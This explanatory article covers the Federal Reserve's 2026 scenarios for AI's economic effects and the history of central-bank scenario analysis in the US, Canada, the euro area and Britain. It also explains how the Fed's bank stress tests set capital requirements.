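# Federal Reserve scenario analysis for AI and its use in interest-rate decisions

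## What the Federal Reserve began in November 2026

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. On 16 November 2026 its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that the Fed's staff had begun to develop several scenarios, or possible paths, for how artificial intelligence (AI) could change the American economy. *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026), his speech at the Fed's Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference in San Francisco, sketches three of them: a boom whose gains spread widely, a boom that leaves many people without work, and a slump that starts when AI earns less than investors had hoped.

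Warsh used the term "SI", short for "super intelligence", throughout. Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, that the Fed adopted the term after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. It refers to AI in general, including the tools that companies already use, and not only to a future machine smarter than any person.

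### The Fed's goals and the economy in late 2026

Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, together called the dual mandate. The Fed aims for inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which tracks the prices of what households consume. It has no numerical target for employment. Economists instead refer to a natural unemployment rate (u*), the lowest unemployment rate that does not push inflation up. Nobody can observe u*, so economists estimate it and often disagree.

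The Fed's main tool is the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) votes on a target range for this rate at regular meetings. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive across the economy, so households and companies spend less and prices rise more slowly, but some jobs are usually lost. A lower rate does the opposite. The effects take many months to arrive, so the committee has to base its decisions on where it expects the economy to go. That is much harder to predict when a technology might or might not transform the economy.

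When Warsh spoke, the committee was worried mostly about inflation. The target range was 3.5 to 3.75 percent in June, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*. The committee raised it by a quarter point in September. On 28 October the committee voted 10 to 2 to hold the range at 3.75 to 4 percent, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026).

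The staff estimates in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September help explain the rise. Inflation was an estimated 3.8 percent over the twelve months to August, and core inflation, which leaves out energy and many foods, was an estimated 3.4 percent. A change of method at the statistics agency would lower these figures to 3.6 and 3.2 percent, still far above the goal. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in July and August, 0.3 percentage points below its average in the second half of 2025.

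Adjusted for inflation, the October rate was mild. The middle of the range is just under 3.9 percent. Subtracting inflation of 3.8 percent leaves a real rate of about 0.1 percent, and subtracting the revised core figure of 3.2 percent leaves about 0.7 percent. These are illustrative calculations, not Fed figures, and they compare an October interest rate with August prices. But they fit what Warsh told reporters in October, in the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). He said that financial conditions had become tighter but that he still would not call them tight, and that inflation had run above the goal for close to six years. He also described a fast-growing economy. Growth was 2.4 percent in the first half of the year and, he thought, faster in the third quarter, with consumer spending likely growing by more than 3 percent and business investment,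 led by high-tech, growing at about a double-digit pace.

The October inflation figures that followed were worse. Rugaber reported that many of Warsh's colleagues responded by signalling support for further rate rises, including one at the December meeting. Warsh described what AI might do over the coming years but gave no indication of what he would do at that meeting, which his audience also wanted to know.

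### The three scenarios

Warsh said little about method. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026), which has the longest quotation in the press, reports that the staff of the Board of Governors, the Fed's governing body in Washington, had begun to evaluate "various contingencies" by applying "stylized, model-based frameworks". "Model-based" means that the staff put assumptions into equations and calculate what follows. "Stylized" means that the equations are deliberately simplified to include only a few important relationships in the economy. Warsh called the results illustrative and said they were not forecasts. He added that many other outcomes were possible, and that the one that turns out most accurate was probably among those others.

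In the most hopeful scenario, the shared boom, AI raises productivity (output per hour of work), and both workers and the owners of capital (companies and machines) gain. Adjusted for inflation, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, grows persistently faster than its long-run average, while the country stays close to full employment.

Warsh also argued that such growth might last, because AI could speed up the search for new ideas and so keep producing improvements. A machine that only makes an existing task cheaper raises output once. After every firm has bought it, output stays higher but growth returns to its old pace. However, Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes him as saying that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside".

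In the boom with job losses, growth is also above the long-run average, but AI replaces many workers, whereas in the shared boom it mostly helps them do their jobs. Warsh named two causes of the higher unemployment, automation and "frictions" in the labour market. Frictions are obstacles that keep people who lose a job from quickly finding another, such as the need to retrain or move house. Together, automation and frictions could push unemployment above u*, the level consistent with full employment. This would be awkward for the central bank because output would be strong while it was missing the employment half of its mandate.

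The slump begins in the financial markets. Companies have invested heavily and share prices have risen on the promise of large profits from AI. If expected returns turn down, share prices could fall, and a slowdown would follow with what Warsh called "a more notable rise in unemployment". The economy would recover in time, he said, but without the productivity gains. This differs from crashes in which investors lost money on a technology that later made everyone richer, as has often happened.

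The September minutes give some idea of how exposed the economy was to such a turn. The Fed official who manages its market operations told the committee that the rise in share prices during 2026 came entirely from strong earnings, actual and expected, and that prices had fallen relative to earnings. This is mildly reassuring, since investors were not paying ever more for each dollar of profit. But share prices also depended a good deal on expected earnings, which fall in the slump. The same official said that lenders were still demanding a wide premium over safe bonds to hold the debt of "hyperscalers", the giant cloud-computing companies building AI data centres. The official attributed this to the large volume of borrowing and its long terms.

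All three scenarios came from a chairman known as an optimist about AI. Warsh had argued that AI would let the economy grow faster without worsening inflation, which might allow lower interest rates. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reported that by October he was warning of a "very bumpy" path. Rugaber noted that in San Francisco, Warsh spent longer on the downsides than in earlier speeches.

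### What Warsh left out

Warsh gave no numbers. "Above its long-run average" could mean a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth a year or three points, and he did not say how far share prices fall in the slump. His remarks support only a rough ranking of unemployment: close to full employment in the shared boom, higher unemployment in the boom with job losses, and apparently higher still ("more notable") in the slump. He also did not give probabilities, name the models, or say when the staff would finish or publish anything.

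Warsh also did not connect the scenarios to any decision on interest rates. Rugaber and Stan (2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*) both reported that he did not comment on rates at all. The Fed might use the scenarios at a new kind of FOMC meeting. In October, Warsh announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would deal only with long-run strategy, with no vote on the federal funds rate expected, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028. Long-range AI scenarios would suit that agenda well, but this is a guess based on the meeting calendar, and Warsh has not said they will be discussed there.

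The most serious gap is inflation. Warsh described growth and jobs in each scenario, and share prices in the slump, but he did not say what happens to consumer prices. Yet he said the committee had spent most of its two-day October meeting on the price side of its mandate. Many of his colleagues thought AI was part of the problem, because building data centres had pushed up the cost of chips, electricity and copper. The Fed's own staff had listed higher prices for technology goods among the causes of higher inflation. Without an inflation path, nobody can work out the appropriate interest rate for a scenario. If unemployment is somewhat above u*, a lower rate makes sense with inflation at 2 percent, but may not with inflation at 4 percent. The staff may well have calculated inflation paths, since most models of the whole economy produce one, but Warsh did not share them.

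Separately from the three scenarios, Warsh warned that AI gives new power to bad actors and said the Fed was thinking especially about weak points in critical infrastructure. Some readers have taken this for a fourth scenario, and Pringle's headline, which runs from a growth boom to attacks on infrastructure, suggests that both were on the staff's list. Warsh did not describe how an attack would affect growth or jobs, and there are no reports of the staff modelling one.

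### Scenarios, forecasts and contingency plans

Three different things are easy to run together here, and press coverage of the speech did so to some extent.

A forecast states what will probably happen. In June 2026, for example, the FOMC's members and the other regional bank presidents published their projections. The median projections, reported in the Federal Reserve's *Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), were for inflation of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 2.3 percent in 2027. If inflation in 2027 turns out to be 4 percent, the forecast for that year will have been wrong. The Fed's staff make their own forecast before each policy meeting, centred on a baseline forecast, which is the single path for the economy that they consider most likely.

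A scenario is an estimate of what would happen under assumed conditions. For example, it might estimate the effects on spending and jobs if returns on AI disappointed and share prices fell by a third (a figure invented for this example). The estimate can be useful even when the conditions are unlikely, and it isn't refuted if they never occur. Events can still show that the scenario was badly made, if share prices do fall by a third and unemployment changes very differently from the estimate. A scenario may include a probability, but Warsh's included none.

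A contingency plan is a decision made in advance. For example, the Fed might commit to cutting the federal funds rate by half a percentage point at its next meeting if share prices fall by a third and unemployment rises by half a percentage point within six months. Such a plan needs a scenario to respond to, but it adds a trigger and a commitment. The FOMC, whose members vote on rates, would have to approve it rather than the staff.

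The phrase "Wall Street-style" comes from the headline of Pringle's Fortune article, not from Warsh. Pringle's reasoning is that big banks habitually plan across a range of outcomes and that Warsh used to work at one, Morgan Stanley. She also wrote that Warsh said the Fed was "conducting contingency planning", but in the words she quotes, he said only that the staff had begun to *evaluate contingencies*, which are things that might happen. Planning for a contingency means deciding what to do if it happens, and Warsh announced no such decision.

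Warsh's reported remarks also give no support to the idea that the Fed has given up its baseline forecast and will now steer by scenarios. Fed staff have long used both. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026), a working paper co-written by a Fed economist, describes staff briefings that set alternative scenarios next to a baseline, a practice much older than the present interest in AI. Part of the confusion may come from Warsh's dislike of the "dot plot", a chart of where each policymaker expects interest rates to go. He declined to submit his own projection in June. But the dot plot shows the policymakers' forecasts, not the staff's, and American Banker reported that even those would continue for the time being.

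### The Productivity and Jobs Task Force

The conference where Warsh spoke was part of a separate project, the task force on productivity and jobs, which is to assess how AI and other widely used technologies are affecting the economy and inform the Fed's policy judgments. It is one of five task forces he announced in June 2026. The others cover the Fed's communications, balance sheet, data sources, and ways of thinking about inflation. Fed staff support the task forces, but according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026), they operate independently and produce findings for the FOMC. Warsh credited the scenarios to the Board's staff, not the task force, and it is unclear how much either group will draw on the other's work.

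The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists three leaders: Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Charles I. (Chad) Jones, a Stanford University economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, an executive vice president of Microsoft who runs its Xbox business. All three know the technology well, but they also work for firms with a large financial stake in it. Senator Warnock's office complained about the choice in August. Its *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) asked for people who represent workers' interests, arguing that AI's threat to jobs bears directly on the Fed's employment goal. The November agenda included academic economists, the president of the Brookings Institution and the chief economist of the job site Indeed, but nobody from a trade union.

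The accounts the task force heard were mostly encouraging and mostly anecdotal. Brown (2026), in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI*, reported that Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, told Warsh that AI had made its engineers five times as productive. The head of a hospital group said that software for writing up appointments saved some doctors two to four hours a day. Such accounts show that large gains are possible in particular jobs, but not how much of the economy consists of those jobs. Warsh's remark about national productivity suggests that the gains had not yet produced a clear break in the figures.

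Andreessen was among the more sceptical speakers. He thinks regulation and weak competition will keep AI from changing health care, education and housing very much, and these are among the largest items in American household budgets. That would limit both job losses and economic gains, and the economy "may just continue to stagnate". This outcome fits none of Warsh's three scenarios, because it includes no boom and does not require a crash. Andreessen said he would contribute this argument to the task force's report, so the FOMC may soon receive a fourth scenario from outside its staff. Jones was in the audience but did not speak because, Andreessen explained, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

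Warsh has asked all five task forces for recommendations by the end of 2026. In October he cautioned that some may be late.

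## How central banks used scenarios before AI

The AI scenarios Warsh announced apply an old method to a new subject. Pringle presented them as a step beyond the Fed's earlier work on AI, which had mostly tracked current trends, such as how many firms of each size had adopted the technology. That may be right for AI, but Fed staff have presented alternative paths for the economy to the FOMC since the 1960s. Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026) counted 1,265 of them in *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*. The first came in April 1968, just after the collapse of an international arrangement for managing the price of gold. Robert Solomon, who ran the staff's international division, described two possible outcomes to the committee. In one, confidence in the gold price returned and the monetary system settled down, and in the other, instability came back.

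The Fed normally keeps its staff's scenarios secret for years, but Warsh described the AI scenarios publicly when his staff had only just begun work on them.

### The alternative scenarios in the staff's briefing book

Before each meeting, FOMC members receive a long confidential briefing from the Board's staff. It had a green cover and was called the Greenbook until 2010, when the Tealbook replaced it. Marketplace's *The Fed's Tealbook ponders alternate economic scenarios* (2025) introduced the Tealbook to a general audience after Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, mentioned it at a press conference. A reporter had asked whether the Fed was modelling mass deportations, and Powell called the alternative scenarios "one of the best things" the staff does.

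Most of the book concerns the baseline forecast, which a large team produces from several models and a good deal of judgement. A scenario gets much less work. According to Herbst and colleagues, the staff usually take a single model, most often the Fed's main model of the American economy, change an assumption and add some judgement. A typical book in the 2000s and 2010s had six or seven scenarios. A table covered real GDP growth, then unemployment, then core inflation, with a row under each for the baseline and every scenario. The staff added the federal funds rate only in 2006.

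The scenarios included good outcomes as well as bad ones. Since 2000, 88 percent of the books have covered at least three of the four combinations of higher or lower growth with higher or lower inflation. The staff did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. From 2008 they said in words whether the risks to their forecast lay mostly on one side, but these judgments had little to do with which scenarios they chose. They did not write more scenarios with weak growth when they thought growth was more likely to fall short of the forecast than to exceed it.

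An exhibit in the December 2018 Tealbook, reproduced in a later Federal Reserve paper, showed the scenarios as coloured lines over shaded bands. The bands came from many random runs of the Fed's model and marked the ranges that should contain the outcome 70 and 90 percent of the time. Readers could therefore see whether a scenario's growth rate was unusual. But many different events can produce the same growth rate, so the bands did not show how likely the particular events in a scenario were.

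Federal Reserve staff also had to guess how the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which read their forecasts, would react in each scenario. For the baseline, they took interest rates from a policy rule, a formula that calculates a suggested rate from inflation and the output gap. The recession scenario in the April 2019 Tealbook assumed a stronger response than the rule would give, because the FOMC had usually responded more strongly in past recessions.

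Sometimes the staff modelled two responses to the same event. The September 2018 Tealbook, part of which Herbst and colleagues reprint, has a scenario called "Higher trade barriers" in which growth in 2019 is −0.3 percent, against 2.5 percent in the baseline. In a second version, labelled "see through", policymakers treat the rise in prices as temporary and do not raise interest rates to fight it, and growth is 0.4 percent. This is about as close as the old scenarios came to a contingency plan, since it roughly estimated how much difference a choice the committee might face would make to growth (0.7 percentage points). But nobody on the FOMC had to commit to either response. When reporters asked Powell about tariffs in December 2024, he referred them to staff scenarios from years before.

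The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets* (2023) reports that the public gets the staff's projections after a five-year delay. If the AI scenarios enter the Tealbook for the December 2026 meeting and the Fed keeps to its usual practice, the public will be able to read them around the start of 2032.

### What the staff expected from the internet boom

The late 1990s are the obvious comparison for AI. Computers and the internet seemed to be raising productivity, share prices had climbed for years, and Federal Reserve staff had to consider both a lasting boom and a crash.

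Federal Reserve staff at first predicted the crash too early. In September 1998 their baseline forecast was for share prices to fall, and they used a scenario to examine a larger fall. Share prices rose instead. The Federal Reserve's *Current Economic and Financial Conditions* (1998), the Greenbook for that November, still predicted a partial fall, but its scenario now assumed that prices would hold steady. In that scenario, growth in 1999 was 2.0 percent instead of the baseline's 1.6 percent, and unemployment at the end of 2000 was 5.0 percent instead of 5.3 percent.

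Both paths were far too pessimistic. Growth over 1999 was about 4.4 percent, based on the quarterly figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product and Corporate Profits Fourth Quarter 2001 "final" estimate* (2002), although some of the gap between the forecasts and this figure comes from later changes in how statisticians measure GDP. Unemployment at the end of 2000 was 4.0 percent, based on figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2002) published a year later. The staff had picked a sensible risk and got its direction right, but the scenario corrected only about a seventh of the baseline's error on growth and less than a quarter of its error on unemployment.

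The following January, the staff still thought shares looked overvalued, but the Federal Reserve's *Current Economic and Financial Conditions* (1999) reports that, "chastened by bitter experience", they would now assume flat prices. The report's scenario had shares rising by 10 percent a year.

A stock market crash appeared again in November 1999, this time as a scenario. That month's table included scenarios with faster and slower productivity growth and with higher and lower share prices. "Wilshire" in the table means the Wilshire 5000, a broad index of American shares. The last row shows growth as the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated it in early 2002.

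| Growth in real GDP over the year, percent | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Faster productivity growth | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Slower productivity growth | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Wilshire rises to 15,000 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Share prices fall by 20 percent | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| What happened | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Two of Warsh's three scenarios have clear precedents in the table. His shared boom resembles the faster-productivity row, and his slump resembles the share-price row. No row resembles his third scenario, the boom with job losses.

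Share prices peaked in March 2000, four months after the staff produced the table, and lost roughly half their value by October 2002. The economy would have grown by 7.1 percent over the two years in the baseline, and by 4.9 percent in the scenario with a 20 percent fall in share prices. It actually grew by 3.2 percent, so the scenario was much closer than the baseline but still too optimistic. (These totals are illustrative arithmetic from the table.) This was partly because share prices fell much further than 20 percent. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also hurt growth, though it had already slowed to an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the spring.

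But the scenario also weakened the wrong part of the economy. Herbst and colleagues describe it as a simple "wealth effect", in which households spend less because falling share prices make them feel poorer. In 2001 consumer spending rose in every quarter. Business investment fell in every quarter, at annual rates of between 8 and 15 percent from the spring onwards, and companies' spending on equipment and software had already begun to shrink at the end of 2000. This matters for the AI slump because investment by technology companies is again a large part of the boom. A model in which falling share prices affect only consumer spending would probably miss most of the damage.

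The scenario of slower productivity growth came closest to what happened over the two years, even though productivity held up well through the downturn. A policymaker who checked only the GDP figures would have concluded that the computer boom had produced no real gains, when the technology was working and investors had overpaid for it.

The FOMC raised the federal funds rate by a quarter of a percentage point at the November 1999 meeting. In its statement, quoted in CNN Money (1999), the committee acknowledged "accelerating productivity" but argued that the economy was growing faster than it could sustain and running short of workers. The statement did not mention the staff's scenarios.

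### The record since 2000

One example isn't enough to judge whether scenarios are any good, and systematic evidence is scarce. Herbst and colleagues, who all work at the Fed, have tested the Fed's own scenarios most thoroughly. For each meeting between 2000 and the start of the pandemic, they measured how far every path, including the baseline, was from actual GDP growth and core inflation a year later, and weighted the two errors equally.

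The baseline was closest to the actual outcome only 16 percent of the time, little better than the roughly 14 percent expected from choosing a path at random. This is weaker evidence against the baseline than it seems, because the staff place it in the middle of a cluster of alternatives. Wherever the economy ends up, one of the alternatives is quite likely to be slightly nearer, but nobody knew beforehand which one. Scenarios about financial markets did better than the baseline in the financial crisis, while the baseline was often the best path available in the calm years from 2012 to 2017.

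The paper also lists the most accurate path of each year, including "Housing Slump" for 2006 and "Business Pessimism" for 2007. These matches are limited evidence of foresight, because eight meetings a year with seven or eight paths each produce about sixty paths, and some will land near the outcome by luck. The most accurate path for 2019 was an October scenario called "Recession", but the recession that arrived within the year was caused by a virus.

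In the financial crisis and again in the pandemic, even the best available scenario missed the size of the change by a wide margin. The paper concludes that scenarios often identified the direction of a coming change but not how large it would be. That seems true of the 1999 table too.

It is unknown whether any scenario ever changed a vote. Herbst and colleagues leave the question of how scenarios affected the FOMC's deliberations to future research. Powell's praise suggests that at least one chairman found the scenarios useful for thinking, but it doesn't show that they changed any votes.

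### Canada, the euro area and Britain

Other central banks have been quicker than the Fed to publish their scenarios, usually when a war, a pandemic or a foreign government's decision made their forecasts unreliable.

The Bank of Canada went furthest, replacing the usual base-case forecast in its April 2025 Monetary Policy Report with two scenarios because nobody could say which tariffs the United States would end up imposing. In one, negotiations removed most of the new tariffs, growth weakened for a while and inflation stayed near the 2 percent target. In the other, a long trade war put Canada into recession and pushed inflation above 3 percent for a time in 2026. The Bank did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and it held its policy rate at 2.75 percent. Governor Tiff Macklem attributed the decision mainly to the uncertainty and said the Bank would wait for more information and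 look less far ahead than usual. The scenarios helped to explain why the Bank was waiting, but neither determined the rate. By October 2025 the Bank had gone back to a base-case forecast.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, has kept a baseline forecast each time it has published scenarios. In June 2020 its baseline was that the euro area's GDP would fall by 8.7 percent that year. It also published a mild pandemic scenario (a fall of 5.9 percent) and a severe one (12.6 percent). GDP actually fell by about 6 percent, close to the mild scenario.

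The next attempt, after Russia invaded Ukraine, went worse. MNI's *ECB Preview* (2026) describes the two scenarios of March 2022. In the adverse one, sanctions and cuts in Russian gas supplies lowered growth by 1.2 percentage points in the first year and raised inflation by 0.8 points. The severe one added a stronger rise in energy prices and more trouble in financial markets. Inflation averaged 8.4 percent in 2022, compared with about 7 percent in the severe scenario. Growth was close to the baseline, although the staff had assumed that very high inflation would come with very weak growth.

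The ECB published scenarios again in March 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies. Its baseline projected inflation of 2.6 percent and growth of 0.9 percent for the year (ING, 2026). The adverse scenario added 0.9 points to inflation and took 0.3 points off growth. For the severe scenario, slides from the ECB (2026) list further destruction of energy infrastructure, nervous financial markets until the end of 2027, and large knock-on effects of energy prices on other prices and wages. According to Debrecen Sun's *Summary of the ECB Governing Council Monetary Policy Meeting (18–19 March 2026)* (2026), the bank's policymakers meant the scenarios as illustrative tools rather than alternative forecasts. Warsh gave almost the same caveat eight months later.

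In these scenarios, the ECB's staff assume by convention that interest rates and government budgets stay as they are in the baseline, as Newsquawk's *ECB Macro Projections (March 2026)* (2026) noted. The severe scenario therefore shows what would happen if inflation climbed and the ECB did nothing new about it, which nobody expects. Investors had to estimate the response themselves. In *ECB has moved to a tightening bias*, economists at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO saw core inflation of around 4 percent and wage growth of nearly 6 percent in the severe scenario for 2027, and guessed that the ECB would raise rates perhaps three times, by a quarter point each. The ECB (2026) said only that it would decide meeting by meeting as data arrived. It included scenarios again in *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026).

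The Bank of England turned to scenarios after an outside review. For years it had published its forecasts for growth and inflation as "fan charts", which show the most likely path inside widening bands that represent the probability of other outcomes. After inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, to examine its methods. He published his report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, in April 2024 (Bernanke, 2024). Its main advice, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, was to abolish the fan charts, which have "weak conceptual foundations", put less emphasis on the central forecast, and publish alternative scenarios regularly. The Bank accepted all twelve recommendations and, in its formal reply, called the review careful and thorough (Bank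 of England, 2024). Bernanke has since made a similar case for the Fed.

The Bank of England has followed the advice on scenarios but kept its central forecast. In autumn 2024 its rate-setting committee described three cases for how persistent British inflation might be, and based that November's forecast on the middle one. In May 2025 it published two scenarios beside the forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. It gave no numerical probabilities, but some members explained their votes partly by saying which scenario they found more convincing. Of all these examples, this one comes closest to using scenarios to explain interest-rate decisions.

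### Can a central bank that publishes scenarios be wrong?

The obvious worry is that a bank that sets out several paths can always point afterwards to the one that came true. The list of yearly winners at the Fed shows how easy this would be. Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report* also objects that the Fed and Sweden's Riksbank already used alternative scenarios and still made forecasting errors much like the Bank of England's. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses to Bernanke introduced by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price argued that basing interest-rate guidance on scenarios might raise British risk premia, the extra return that investors demand for bearing uncertainty.

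Continuum's point is true but proves little, because scenarios are meant to prepare policymakers for errors in the forecast and can do that without improving it. The reply to the main worry is that a single forecast can also mislead people, because it looks precise. The Fed's baseline was the closest path at only about one meeting in six. If a bank publishes only a single forecast, the public can easily judge whether it was right but learns little about how large an error the bank expects.

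The worry matters less if a bank publishes a central forecast alongside its scenarios, because critics can still hold the bank to that forecast. The ECB and the Bank of England kept a central forecast, but the Bank of Canada went six months without one. Even then, outsiders could test a scenario against events if its assumed conditions came about. The ECB's 2022 scenarios do badly on that test, and the Fed's 1999 share-price scenario does only moderately well.

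Such a test needs numbers, and Warsh gave none in San Francisco. Almost any boom or slump would fit one of his three scenarios.

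## Scenarios in bank stress tests and Wall Street planning

As a bank regulator, the Fed already publishes one recession scenario a year with exact numbers. In the 2026 version, unemployment climbs to 10 percent and share prices fall by 58 percent. The Fed uses the scenario in a stress test, which calculates how much each large bank would lose in such a recession, and normally uses the result to set the amount of capital the bank must have. Pringle compared Warsh's AI scenarios with the planning that Wall Street firms do for themselves, not with these stress tests.

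| | Bank stress test | An investor's bull, base and bear cases | The Fed's AI scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could each large bank survive a severe recession and keep lending? | Is this investment worth its price? | How might AI change growth and jobs? |
| Who picks the scenarios | The Fed's Board, after public comment | The investor's own analysts | The Board's staff |
| Probabilities | None | Often one for each case | None so far |
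| What follows | A capital requirement, by formula | Buying, selling or hedging | Nothing announced |

### What bank capital is

Banks mostly lend out other people's money. A bank with $100 of loans might have funded them with $90 from depositors and $10 from shareholders, and that $10 is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay $6, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors can still get all their money back. If borrowers fail to repay $12, the loss exceeds the bank's capital and it cannot repay all its depositors in full.

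Regulators pay most attention to common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is essentially shareholders' equity. They divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the main weights as 0 percent for US government debt, 50 percent for most mortgages and 100 percent for most corporate loans. A bank with $100 billion of each would have $150 billion of risk-weighted assets.

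The Fed ran its first stress test in 2009, during the financial crisis, and adopted a rule in 2012 that made the tests annual. The Fed's April 2025 proposal, *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, describes how some banks kept paying dividends and bonuses during the crisis while their finances got worse. Regulators responded by requiring banks to hold a buffer of capital above the minimum. A bank that dips into its buffer may stay open and keep lending, but it faces limits on what it can pay out.

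### The 2026 test, step by step

The Fed begins its bank stress test by choosing a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describes the 2026 scenario as a severe global recession that starts when investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the scenario's main numbers with those of the year before, as follows.

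| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment rate | 10% (up 5.9 points) | 10% (up 5.5 points) |
| Real GDP, peak to trough | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Three-month Treasury rate, after its fall | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury rate, after its fall | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The Federal Reserve (2026) published the final numbers in February with the same caveat Warsh later gave for the AI scenarios, that they "are not forecasts". It gave no probability for the recession, and it follows published guides to decide how severe the recession should be. Unemployment has to reach at least 10 percent, so the assumed rise is larger when unemployment starts out low. This is deliberate, because banks tend to feel safest after several good years, when a fixed rise in unemployment would test them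 least.

The Fed then feeds the scenario and detailed data from each bank into its own models, which estimate how many borrowers would default, what the bank's investments would be worth, and how much income it would still earn. It also tests banks with large trading businesses against a sudden shock to world markets and, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, the default of their largest trading partner. The Fed tests the biggest banks every year and most of the smaller ones with at least $100 billion in assets every other year. It tested 32 banks in 2026 and 22 in 2025.

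The models projected combined losses of nearly $708 billion for the 32 banks. Loans accounted for $625 billion of this, and credit cards alone for nearly a third of all losses, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress*. But banks keep collecting interest in a recession, and this income offset much of the losses. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, then recovered to 12.7 percent by early 2028. Every bank stayed above the 4.5 percent minimum.

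The fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in other recent years, even though projected loan losses were larger than in 2025. The Fed explains that high interest rates and recent loan growth had raised the banks' projected income. The 2025 test also covered a different group of banks.

### From projected losses to required capital

In the last step, the Fed turns each bank's result into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. It takes the largest fall in the bank's CET1 ratio during the scenario and adds the dividends the bank plans to pay over four quarters, also as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is this total or 2.5 percent, whichever is larger.

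Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $25 billion of CET1 capital, a ratio of 12.5 percent. In the scenario its ratio falls to 9.6 percent, and it plans to pay $1.2 billion in dividends, which is 0.6 percent. The buffer is then:

(12.5 − 9.6) + 0.6 = 3.5 percent

Adding the 4.5 percent minimum gives a total requirement of 8 percent, or $16 billion. The bank has $9 billion more than it needs. The very largest banks must also meet a surcharge of at least 1 percent, because their failure would do the most harm. A bank that dislikes its result can ask the Fed to reconsider it, or it can cut its planned dividends. Halving the dividends in this example would lower the buffer to 3.2 percent.

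The formula is still in force, but a bank with these results in June 2026 would not have received a new buffer. The Board voted in February to leave all buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could run the test with models the public had been able to criticise. The calculation in the example should apply to the 2027 test. From 2028, the Fed will average the falls in a bank's ratio from its two latest tests before adding dividends. If this bank's ratio had fallen by only 1.9 points the year before, the average fall would be 2.4 points and the buffer 3.0 percent.

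The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the requirements for 33 banking companies. JPMorgan Chase's total requirement is 11.5 percent, which includes the minimum buffer of 2.5 percent and a surcharge of 4.5 percent. Morgan Stanley's total is 11.8 percent, which includes a buffer of 4.3 percent. Fourteen of the companies have the minimum buffer, two of them only because they have not yet had one based on a stress test. A harsher recession in the test would not change the requirement for some of these banks, because the formula's result could rise and still be below 2.5 percent.

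### Opening the scenarios and models to comment

For most of the stress test's history, the Fed told banks the scenario each year but did not disclose exactly how its models used it to estimate losses. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the tests, and groups representing large banks sued it the same month to demand more openness and a say in the rules.

The Fed proposed the two-year averaging in April 2025. In October it proposed to publish its models and scenarios every year and to invite comments on the scenarios, and on any important change to the models, before using them (Federal Reserve, 2025). The October proposal also updated the guides for unemployment and house prices and created guides for seven more variables, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

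The Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). 鲍, writing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them as largely the same as the proposals (*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Each bank with a large trading business will now face two different market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

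The Fed's main argument for averaging is that capital requirements vary too much from year to year, which makes it hard for banks to plan their lending. It expects the changes to cut this volatility by about half without much effect on the overall level of capital. In April 2025, it estimated that averaging alone would reduce volatility by about 17 percent, or 44 percent for the banks subject to the surcharge.

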